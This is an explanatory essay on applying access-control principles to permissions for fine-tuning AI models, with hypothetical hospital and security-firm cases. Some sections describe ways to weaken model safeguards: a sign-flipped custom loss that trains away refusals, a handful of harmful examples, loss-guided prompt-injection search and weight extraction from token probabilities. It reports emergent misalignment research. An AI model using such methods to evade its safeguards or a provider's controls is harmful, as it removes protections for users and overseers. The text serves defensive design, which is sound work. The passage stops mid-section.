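# Designing tiered permissions for model customization with access control principles

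## Model customization and the basic ideas of access control

Model customization means changing how an AI provider's model behaves, either by training it further or by altering its settings. A customer may supply examples of the work it wants done, choose how the training runs, ask the provider to relax a safeguard, or take a copy of the finished model. Each gives the customer a different amount of control, and a provider with thousands of customers needs general rules for deciding what each may do. Access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which object, has dealt with similar decisions since people began sharing computers in the 1960s.

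A hypothetical hospital wants a model that summarises discharge notes, the documents its doctors write when a patient goes home. A hypothetical security firm wants one that reads malware reports and identifies how each attack was meant to work. The hospital's main worry is confidentiality, since its training data describes real patients. The security firm's analysts would get little use from a model that refuses to discuss malicious code, but one that discusses it freely would also be of some use to criminals.

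### Training a model further

A language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The base model is the one a customer starts from. Further training, usually called fine-tuning, uses new material to adjust the weights a little at each step. During training, the software saves copies of the model called checkpoints. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference for programmers, describes a checkpoint as ready to use, so a job stopped halfway may already have produced a working model.

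Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a guide to its Foundry service, lists three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and the outputs the customer wants. Microsoft's sample job pairs medical research articles with their abstracts and runs through the data three times. The hospital's job would be similar, with a full discharge note as the input and a doctor's summary as the desired output.

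Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In the example from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a user asks how cold San Francisco is. The better answer gives the forecast with temperatures, while the worse one describes the weather only as not particularly cold. The method suits a hospital whose doctors can recognise a good summary more easily than they can define one.

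In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes a response, a program called a grader scores it, and training shifts the weights toward responses that score well. The customer supplies no answers for the model to imitate. *Fine-Tuning Step by Step*, a tutorial from the software company Progress, explains that a grader can be a simple string comparison or another language model. The security firm might use one that checks whether the model named the right malware family. The grader is as sensitive as any dataset because whoever writes it decides what the training rewards.

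All three methods have hyperparameters, which are the settings of the training run. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step, and others set the number of passes over the data or the number of examples in a batch. Preference training adds a hyperparameter called beta, which ranges from 0 to 2 in OpenAI's service. A higher beta keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour and gives the new preferences less influence.

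Providers can also withdraw these services. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, then on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop new jobs for the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. This is already a crude permission scheme, since a customer's access depends on its past use.

### Adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, which produces a new file as large as the original. Most customers need much less. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a method that freezes the base weights and trains a small set of extra ones beside them, called an adapter. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the customized model uses

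W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is a hyperparameter that sets the adapter's size. B starts at zero, so before training the adapter has no effect at all. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, the width in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers. An adapter of rank 4 adjusts 98,304.

Hu and colleagues trained adapters of that rank on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 and cut the saved checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A provider could then store a hundred customized versions in about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. In a case similar to the hospital's, *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used adapters of rank 8 to train a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model to write clinical notes, updating under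 1% of the weights.

An adapter is useless without its base model, so a provider can let the hospital download its adapter and give away very little. The provider can also add BA to the base weights and store the sum as one ordinary model, a step that *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant of the method, treats as routine. But a customer who has both its adapter and the merged model can subtract BA from the merged weights to recover W₀, the provider's base model.

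### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave access control its standard picture. There is a set of things to protect, the objects, and a set of parties that act on them, which Lampson called domains and most later writers call subjects. A subject can be a person or a program. A table has one row for each subject and one column for each object, and each cell holds the rights that the subject has over the object. Here is a small one for the hospital, filled in the way an ordinary file system would do it:

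| | Base model | Discharge notes | Summary adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records officer | | read, write | |
| Training engineer | train | train on | owner, run |
| Ward software | | | run |

An empty cell means no access. The engineer can start a training job that uses the notes but cannot read them. The ward software can only send a note to the customized model and get a summary back.

Real systems have too many subjects and objects to store the whole table, and most of its cells are empty, so they store it in parts. The column for the discharge notes, for example, becomes an access list that lets the records officer read and write the notes and the engineer train on them. The system keeps this list with the notes and checks it whenever someone requests access. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* describes such a list for a single fine-tuned checkpoint, where an organization's owner enters the projects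 that may use it.

The engineer's row, by contrast, is a set of capabilities to train the base model, train on the notes, and own and run the adapter. The engineer, or the engineer's program, holds these capabilities and presents one with each request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that names the object it gives access to. Access lists and capabilities record the same permissions, but they make different questions easy to answer. An access list shows who can use the patient notes. The row shows everything the engineer can access, which is more useful to the hospital when the engineer resigns.

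Rights can also change, which makes the table harder to review. Under Lampson's rules, the owner of an object can add any right over it to any row, so the engineer can let new software run the adapter without anyone's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user called O'Hara and a file X. To know whether O'Hara could ever reach the file, a reviewer must check whether O'Hara has rights to it, whether O'Hara can change who has those rights, and whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to make such changes. A hospital that reviews only the "run" entries will therefore miss anyone who can add new ones.

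### The reference monitor

A table of rights is only effective if a component of the system enforces it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, calls this component a reference monitor. It checks every request from a subject to use an object against the authorized rights. When the hospital's engineer submits a training job, the monitor must look up at least two cells, "train" on the base model and "train on" for the notes, and refuse the job if either right is missing.

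Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. The report measured a Honeywell operating system of the day against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. A training service fails the second requirement if its public interface checks permissions but the job scheduler behind it does not.

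Anderson also acknowledged that the idea assumes the system has correctly identified every user and the machines are physically secure. Once a customer runs the weights on its own hardware, the provider's monitor no longer controls the user's access to the model.

### Design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Six of them matter most for customization:

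- Least privilege: every person and program should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs. The hospital's engineer can train on one base model and cannot download its weights.
- Fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. When the provider adds a new base model to its catalogue, no customer can train it until somebody fills in the cell.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object, during recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. If the hospital dismisses its engineer while a job is running, the engineer's next request for a checkpoint fails, because the service looks the permission up again.
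- Separation of privilege: where feasible, a lock should need two keys. The security firm gets a relaxed safeguard only when its own head of security and a reviewer at the provider have both approved it.
- Economy of mechanism: the protection should be small and simple, because ordinary use does not reveal its flaws and people have to find them by inspection. One permission service for training, downloading and deployment is easier to inspect than three.
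- Psychological acceptability: the controls should be easy enough that people apply them correctly out of habit. An administrator who can tick "may train on patient notes" will make fewer mistakes than one who must assemble the same permission from forty technical operations.

Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles more as warnings than as laws: a design that breaks one deserves a second look. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not become widely used. Anderson's monitor depends on the last two.

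### Permission to make something new

These ideas were developed for files. A permission to read a file governs an object that already exists, and whoever grants it can open the file first. A permission to train a model lets someone create a new object, which the grantor can't inspect beforehand. Recording the new object in the table is easy. In Lampson's system, when a program creates a file, the file gets a new name and a new column, and the program becomes its owner. It is harder to decide which other permissions belong in that column.

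One old approach is to have a new object inherit the restrictions on its inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that tracked every input used to make a file and gave the file the highest secrecy label among them. Under that rule, an adapter trained on patient notes is as confidential as the notes, which seems right. In the table above, however, the engineer isn't allowed to read the notes but can query a model trained on them, and the model might repeat parts of them.

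Inheritance is coarse, though, because a model has no internal boundaries. Saltzer and Schroeder's general scheme puts a wall with a guarded door around each thing that needs separate protection, but a model trained on cardiology and psychiatry notes together has no psychiatry section of the weights to lock. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that current language models lack built-in mechanisms for fine-grained control. One workaround is to train a separate adapter for each group of users and enforce the separation outside the model.

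Labels also say nothing about behaviour, and here the ingredients can be a poor guide. Researchers led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o on nothing but insecure computer code and found that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much the effect varies. They trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets chosen to produce it, with the same training procedure throughout, and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and r′ the rate after, their score is

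(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to the size of the model. Part of the top score may reflect damage to the model's general competence, and the adapters may simply have had less grip on Qwen's unusual architecture. Each combination also had only one training run. Even so, a reviewer who had approved a dataset after seeing it tried on one base model would have learned little about another.

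When the researchers kept the same prompts but substituted well-behaved answers, the effect nearly vanished, so the hospital's careful summaries of medical notes are probably safe in this respect. The result is also somewhat reassuring for the security firm, since an alarming subject does not seem to be enough on its own to cause the effect. Why the effects of narrow training spread at all "remains open", according to Domingues and colleagues, and the data may be only part of the explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that many claims about which data do most harm overlook basic hyperparameters such as the learning rate. If these also contribute, permission to change them is a safety matter as well as a technical one.

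Making the creator the owner, as file systems do, therefore looks wrong for trained models. The hospital's engineer could finish training a model and connect it to the wards the same afternoon. OpenAI's service tests each finished model in 13 safety categories before deployment and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. In the hospital's table, a similar rule would replace the engineer's "owner, run" with "test" and leave the ward software's cell empty until the model has passed.

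## The separate permissions over weights, data and training settings

In the hospital's access table, the engineer's single permission to "train" on a base model covers several operations. To run a job, the engineer picks a starting model, supplies data, chooses hyperparameters and watches the results, and a provider could allow some of these while refusing others. The design therefore starts by listing what each operation enables, what can go wrong with it, and whether the provider can take it back.

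After revoking a permission, a provider can nearly always refuse the customer's future requests, but it often can't undo what earlier requests produced.

### Weights

The most basic permission lets a customer query a model, meaning send it text and get text back. The hospital's ward software needs nothing more. But a customer who collects enough outputs can use them to train a different model to imitate the first, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies doing this on an industrial scale, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. A provider can close these accounts but can't recover the outputs already collected. Anthropic's early estimate is that its newer defences have cut the data these companies collect by 90 to 99%.

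Permission to train an adapter lets a customer change the model's behaviour while the base weights stay frozen. The adapted model may misbehave in ways that nobody foresaw from the data, but the provider can restore the original model by removing the adapter. This makes adapter training the easiest kind to reverse.

One kind of permission to start from an earlier checkpoint covers the customer's own checkpoints. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers continue training a Gemini model they have already tuned, such as by adding reinforcement fine-tuning to a model that has learned a strict format from examples. If a reviewer compares each version only with the one before it, five small, acceptable changes can add up to a model the reviewer would have rejected. Comparing every version with the original base model avoids this.

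A customer may also start from a checkpoint that the provider saved before finishing the model. Nova Forge, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, offers checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models from pre-training, mid-training and post-training, which are successive stages of development. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* recommends the pre-trained checkpoint to customers with large volumes of unstructured text, because the model is best able to learn new domains at that stage. A hospital with decades of notes would be one such customer. However, Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that pretrained models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Later training adds those skills and usually most of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A customer who starts from an early checkpoint has to add all of this itself, and AWS's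 *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a toolkit for aligning the model with Amazon's guidelines during training. Withdrawing the checkpoint later does not affect the models that customers have already built on it.

Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, lets a customer make deeper changes than an adapter allows, but it costs more. AWS offers both methods. Google trains adapters for Gemini and offers full fine-tuning on open models such as Llama 3.1. After full fine-tuning, the provider has no adapter to detach and can only delete the whole model.

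How much access a customer gains by downloading an adapter depends on whether they can also get the base model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Downloading Weights*, part of the manual for its training service Tinker, shows how to download an adapter through a link that expires. The expiry doesn't affect files already downloaded. The customer can then merge the adapter into the base model, which Thinking Machines Lab tells customers to get from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Anyone with a Tinker adapter can therefore build the complete customized model and run it anywhere. An adapter for a secret base model gives away far less, as long as the customer never gets the merged model too.

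Tinker also has a separate command that makes a checkpoint public, and Thinking Machines Lab lets only the owner of the training run use it. This restriction prevents accidental publication more than deliberate leaks, since anyone who has downloaded the checkpoint can share it without the command.

Downloading the full model gives the customer nearly every other permission in this inventory, because the customer can then run and modify the model on its own computers. The provider cannot revoke this permission after the download, although it can distribute some safeguards with the weights.

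### Data and graders

Customers influence what the model learns mainly by uploading data. The hospital has to guard against the model repeating a patient's details, while the provider worries that a dataset will teach it something harmful. Either can delete the file afterwards, but the model keeps what it learned, so fully withdrawing the data means deleting the model too. Customers of the classic version of Microsoft's Foundry can delete the model at any time, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*.

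Nova Forge also lets customers mix their own data with Amazon-curated data at every stage of training. This guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained only on discharge notes gets worse at everything else. In the access matrix, the customer can "train on" Amazon's data but not "read" it, the same right the hospital's engineer has over the notes. This carries the same risk that the finished model will leak the data. Amazon can withdraw its data from future jobs, but not from models already trained on it.

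Permission to supply a grader should be split into two permissions, one for Python functions and one for web services. Google accepts either a Python function, which it runs in a sandbox, or the address of a web service that receives the model's candidate answers and returns a score. It can combine up to 16 of these reward functions in one job. Nova Forge favours the web service because a customer may want to use a physics simulator or an internal test system that would not fit in a short Python file. A provider can read a Python function before the job starts and keep a copy. With a web service, the provider sees only the scores, and the customer can change the program that produces them during the job. The service also receives every candidate answer, so the customer can easily use it to collect outputs in bulk.

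The security firm might need the web service anyway, because checking whether a model has understood a piece of malware may involve running the malware, and no provider would want that on its own machines. Whichever form the grader takes, a provider can stop the current job or refuse the grader for the next one, but it has to discard the model to undo the effects of rewards the grader has already given.

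### Training settings

OpenAI exposes three hyperparameters for supervised fine-tuning: the number of passes over the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists passes, adapter size and the same kind of multiplier, and advises customers to leave them all alone on their first job. They have some bearing on safety:

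- Passes over the data: extra passes help the model learn from a small dataset, and also make it likelier to memorise individual records. For the hospital this is probably the most sensitive of the four.
- Learning rate: a higher rate moves the model further from its tested behaviour at each step. Because customers set a multiplier, the provider still chooses the starting value and can cap the range.
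- Batch size: this mainly affects how steadily training proceeds and how much memory it takes. There is little reason to restrict it except cost.
- Adapter size: a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks. In late 2025 Google Cloud allowed sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Small adapters aren't automatically safe, since Domingues and colleagues produced their misaligned models with adapters too.

A provider can tighten any of these limits for the next job, with no effect on finished models.

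Choosing the loss function is a much larger permission. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and in supervised fine-tuning it falls as the model gives the customer's example answers a higher probability. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* explains that Tinker's customers can pick a loss from a preset list or write their own. A custom loss can train the model to do the opposite of what the data shows. Suppose the security firm submits a thousand polite refusals to write malware. A reviewer who checked only this dataset would find nothing wrong. The usual loss would teach the model to refuse, but if the firm flips the sign of the loss, training lowers the probability of those refusals and the model learns to stop giving them.

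The provider may never see the loss function at all. When a Tinker customer writes a custom one, as Thinking Machines Lab describes, the server works out the log-probability ℓᵢ of each target token (a word or piece of a word) and sends these numbers to the customer. The customer's computer calculates the loss L and how much it changes with each log-probability, gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, and sends the gᵢ back. The server then trains on the sum of gᵢℓᵢ, holding the gᵢ fixed. By the chain rule, for any trainable weight θ,

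∂(Σ gᵢℓᵢ)/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ)(∂ℓᵢ/∂θ) = ∂L/∂θ

so the weights move exactly as they would if the server had the formula. All the provider gets is a list of numbers. It could look for positive values of gᵢ, which push a token's probability down, but ordinary preference and reinforcement training produces those as well.

Permission to write the training loop gives the customer even more control. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the service as four functions. The function "sample" generates text, "forward_backward" computes how the weights should change, "optim_step" makes the change and "save_state" stores the result. The customer's own program, which can run on a laptop, can call them in any order. That program, rather than a settings form, then determines the number of passes and the order of the examples. A provider that wants to limit passes has to count them from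 the calls it receives.

The provider can check permissions at each of the four functions and can refuse the next call in the middle of a run. It could also grant access to each function separately. For example, an outside auditor with access to "sample" and "forward_backward" but not "optim_step" could measure a model closely but not alter it.

### Feedback from training

Training services show the customer metrics such as the loss at each step or the probability the model gives to each token. The hospital's engineer needs some of these to notice when a model has begun to memorise its examples. But a customer can also learn something about the base model from them, so a provider should make access to them a permission too.

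Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used Google's reported training loss to attack Gemini. They wanted wording that would make the model obey instructions hidden in a document. To compare candidate wordings, they submitted each one as a training example with the answer they hoped for, and set the learning rate so low that training barely changed the model. The reported loss then showed how likely the model was to give that answer. Their attacks succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time. The attack needed both the loss values and the freedom to choose a tiny learning rate, and either permission is fairly harmless without the other. A provider could block this version by setting a minimum learning rate or by reporting only average losses over many examples.

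Token probabilities can expose part of a model's weights. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This produces one score per token, perhaps 100,000 in all, but the scores can vary in only h independent directions. Someone who reconstructs the scores from token probabilities for more than h different prompts can count those directions to find h and, with more algebra, recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and found that h was 1,024 in one and 2,048 in the other. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The matrix is only one layer of many, so this is far from stealing the whole model, but a provider can't undo the leak without retraining.

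This is hardly a problem for Tinker. Its base models are open-weight, so customers could compute for themselves anything the probabilities reveal about those models.

### What providers offer in late 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reported that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered some form of fine-tuning for models whose weights they kept private. Two of the three have since pulled back. OpenAI is closing fine-tuning in stages, removing customers' permission to train models but letting them still query the ones they have tuned. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises that customers can keep using their tuned models until it retires the base model. For tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and some other models, that date is 23 October 2026.

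Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own interface, though it invites interested customers to ask about it. The public route was Bedrock, an AWS service that hosts models from several developers. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for one small model, Claude 3 Haiku. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed no other Claude model, and customers could tune Haiku only in the Oregon region. The model reached end of life there on 10 September, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. Cohere, a smaller developer, had already deprecated its fine-tuning in September 2025.

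Some companies have granted the broadest permission by publishing their models' weights. Thinking Machines Lab published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reported that customers could also tune it on Tinker. Amazon released Ergo, also with open weights, on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). In Amazon's tests on its own software tasks, Ergo solved 65.4%, more than the previous generation of closed models but well below the 85.3% solved by Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

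| Service | Weights | Data and graders | Training settings | What the customer can take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Train selected models. Closed to newcomers on 7 May 2026 and to inactive customers on 2 July; no new jobs for anyone from 6 January 2027 | Upload; supply a grader | Passes, batch size, learning rate; beta for preference training | No weights |
| Google Cloud (Gemini) | Train an adapter; continue from own checkpoints | Upload; up to 16 reward functions | Passes, adapter size, learning rate | Model runs at a Google endpoint |
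| Anthropic (Claude) | Query; fine-tuning only by enquiry | None | None | No weights |
| Microsoft (Foundry, classic, serverless) | Train supported models; delete the result | Upload | Passes, among others | No weights |
| AWS (Nova Forge) | Train an adapter or all weights; start from early checkpoints | Upload; mix with Amazon's data; run own reward service | Own training loop | Model stays in the customer's AWS account |
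| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | Train an adapter on an open model | Own data and rewards | Own loss function and training loop | Adapter |
| Inkling, downloaded | Everything possible with the finished weights | Own data and rewards | All | Full model |

### Why one scale of openness is not enough

Earlier writers placed access to models on a single scale. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers could avoid choosing between publishing a model and hiding it by keeping it on their own servers and letting outsiders interact with it under controls. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided the range into six levels: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. This scale suits a developer deciding how to release a new model but is less useful for deciding what a particular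 customer may change.

Solaiman's gradient places Inkling's downloadable weights above anything that stays on a provider's servers, including Nova Forge. Yet a Nova Forge customer can start from a half-finished model and mix in the provider's own training data, and downloading a finished model allows neither. Of the other fifteen permissions in this inventory, the full download effectively includes thirteen, and Nova Forge provides the remaining two.

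Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order. Treat each grant as a set of permissions, and say that one grant is at least as large as another if it contains everything in the other. Some pairs can then be ranked and others can't. Suppose the two customers need the following:

- Hospital: query, upload data, train an adapter, download the adapter.
- Security firm: query, upload data, train an adapter, supply a grader.

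Neither customer's permissions include all of the other's, so a system in which each tier includes every permission of the tiers below can't fit both. If the firm is in the higher tier, it can download an adapter that it has no use for, and the provider can't take that copy back. If the hospital is in the higher tier, or both are in the same one, the hospital can write graders, which its own set of permissions doesn't include. Adding more tiers doesn't help, because one customer would still be above the other or both would share a tier.

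Numerical limits create the same problem. A grant of ten passes with an adapter of size 4 allows more passes but a smaller adapter than a grant of three passes with size 8, so neither includes the other. Even if every permission is a yes or no, sixteen of them make 65,536 possible sets, while a ladder in which each level adds permissions to the one below can have at most 17 levels. Many of those sets are pointless, such as any that include the right to choose a batch size but not the right to train.

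## Granting no more than the task requires

With so many possible sets of permissions, a provider needs a way to choose one for each customer. Least privilege is the obvious aim, and the provider can turn it into a procedure:

1. Start with no permissions.
2. Add a permission only when the task fails without it.
3. Bound it, by naming the model, the data, the number of jobs or the range of settings.
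4. Give it an expiry date.
5. After a fixed period, compare the permissions granted with those used, and remove the rest.

The second step works best as a rehearsal. The hospital's engineer could try the whole job on twenty invented discharge notes, with the service refusing each request that lacks a permission and naming the one it lacks. The hospital might end up with this grant:

| Permission | Bound | Expiry | Used in first 90 days |
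|---|---|---|---|
| Upload data | Discharge notes only | 90 days | Yes |
| Train an adapter | One base model, ten jobs | 90 days | Yes |
| Change hyperparameters | Up to ten passes; learning rate within a set range | 90 days | Yes |
| See training metrics | Losses averaged over many examples | 90 days | Yes |
| Query the tuned model | Ward software only, once the model has passed its tests | One year | Yes |
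| Download the adapter | One copy | 90 days | No |

The download permission's expiry date only limits when the hospital may take its copy. The provider should grant irreversible permissions like this one last and for the shortest time. OpenAI's 60-day inactivity rule was a crude version of the fifth step because it cut off a customer's access to the whole service at once.

### The privilege gap

The comparison in the last step produces a number, the privilege gap:

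gap = (granted − used) / granted

The hospital used five of its six permissions, so its gap is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the provider had switched on all sixteen permissions in the inventory and the hospital had used the same five, the gap would have been 11/16, or about 0.69. Researchers have found similarly large gaps on phones and in cloud accounts. The formula also works for a single bound. If the engineer may make ten passes over the data and never makes more than three, the gap for that setting is 0.7 and the provider can lower the limit.

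The gap counts every permission equally, so it would still have been 0.17 if the hospital's unused permission had been the right to download the whole model. A provider could instead weight permissions by the damage they allow. With a weight of 10 for the full download and 1 for each of the others, that gap rises to 10/15, or 0.67. The weights are a matter of judgement, but they rank dangerous unused permissions first.

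Use is also an imperfect sign of need. The hospital may want to keep an unused permission to download its adapter in case the provider withdraws the service, and a misused permission still counts as used. The gap between permissions granted and permissions used helps identify which ones to question, but someone still has to ask whether they are needed.

Nova Forge shows how a provider can make it difficult to grant only limited access. To subscribe, AWS requires customers to sign in under a role with a subscription tag and one of two ready-made policies, AdministratorAccess or AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. The first allows every operation on every resource in the customer's account. The second is narrower but still allows most operations in SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service. The documented check matches these policies by name, so a custom policy with only the necessary operations would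 apparently fail. A customer can reduce the risk by using one role only to manage the subscription and giving its engineer another for daily work, but it has to think of this itself, and giving the engineer full access is easier.

### What a little training can do

A customer who can upload data and start a fine-tuning job may be able to weaken a model's safeguards, which is a reason to limit even these ordinary-looking permissions. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat and found that ten harmful examples were enough to override many of the models' safeguards. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, puts the cost at under $0.20 for the OpenAI model. Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a customer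 could do this by accident.

Those models are now old, and later researchers have tried to work out how much of the damage comes from the data and how much from the way people train. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two small open models on harmless general instructions and then measured how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful requests:

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
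|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

This is a good reason to grant adapter training before full fine-tuning, and to limit the number of examples. The adapter's protection comes partly from how little training it had. With five passes over the data and a batch size of 32, a hundred examples produce about twenty weight updates, and 5,000 examples produce nearly eight hundred.

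The figures for full fine-tuning probably overstate what a competent customer would do. On Llama, training on 5,000 examples also cut the score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 28.0%, and no engineer who checked would have released that model. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings cause much of the damage that people blame on fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions, and 16.0% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and the number of batches combined into each update reduced this to 4.6% and left the model about as useful as before. Keeping a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point, reduced it to about 2.7%. They counted an answer as safe if it contained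 a stock refusal phrase, a crude test but one they applied to every setting.

Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that at this rate their model went astray early and did not recover, however many passes followed. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the learning rate should have a firm upper limit. A provider may also set a minimum to stop customers from using the reported loss to probe the base model. Batch size should be bounded too, even though it otherwise looks like a question of cost, because small batches did more harm.

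The evidence on passes is less consistent. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 checkpoints from two small models and found that harmful answers either increased with further passes or stayed at a raised level. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the earlier study, found a different pattern in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then improved, and by the fifth pass both of the 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues also saw unsafe answers fall, from 15.6% to 8.6%, when they trained for longer at a low learning rate.

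A strict limit of two passes could therefore stop the hospital's model at its worst point. The hospital still needs a limit to curb memorisation, but it shouldn't expect the limit to preserve refusals. Testing the checkpoint it plans to use is a better safeguard, though the tests are noisy. When Fraser and colleagues repeated a run, changing only the random seed, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled after four passes ranged from 73% to 82%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and that the automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe.

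The data matters at least as much as the settings. Fraser and colleagues had a model answer the training questions and then trained it on its own answers, which did far less harm than training it on answers written by people. They concluded that the damage comes mainly from new content or an unfamiliar format. Kim and colleagues found that training on the instruction dataset ORCA left the rate of unsafe answers at 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. They could not fully explain why, and until someone can, a provider has no sound way to approve a dataset just because it looks harmless.

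The most worrying result for the hospital concerns confidentiality. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained several models, including five of OpenAI's, on 3,000 examples of an office assistant completing tasks. In one version the assistant asked before looking through the user's emails and files, and in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. The assistant solved the tasks equally well in both versions, and neither contained a privacy violation. The researchers then tested whether the models could tell when sharing personal information was appropriate in unrelated situations. Relative to the original models, accuracy fell by an average of 70% after training on the version where the assistant didn't ask, and by less than 1.5% after training on the version where it did.

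Real customer-support conversations caused a smaller drop (17% to 19%), while the models' scores on a standard safety test moved by at most 2%. School mathematics caused almost no drop. A hospital that trains only a summariser would probably see a drop closer to that from mathematics than to that from training an assistant, though nobody has tested discharge notes. If the hospital later trains an assistant that can open patient records, the examples should show the assistant asking before it opens them. Least privilege then applies to the behaviour in the training data as well as to the people supplying it.

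Damage to refusals seems easier to repair. Guo and colleagues traced it mainly to the model's last layers. The tuned model still produced an internal signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals, and after 5,000, fifty were enough. A provider could add safety examples at the end of every job and give no customer permission to skip them. Guo and colleagues didn't test the largest models, so it is unknown whether this works on them.

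Other defences also depend on what the customer may change. *AsFT* (2025) compares its method, which restricts the direction in which training can move the weights, with defences that alter the training data. The data-based defences worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, so a provider that relies on them has to keep the customer's learning rate within that range.

### Who may use a model trained on restricted documents

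Least privilege also applies to the people who use the finished model. A cardiac nurse with no right to read psychiatry notes shouldn't be able to get their contents from a model that has learned them. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, offer a simple rule: a person may use a tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. If D is the set of training documents and A(d) is the access list of document d, the model's permitted users are

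U(D) = ⋂ A(d), taken over every d in D

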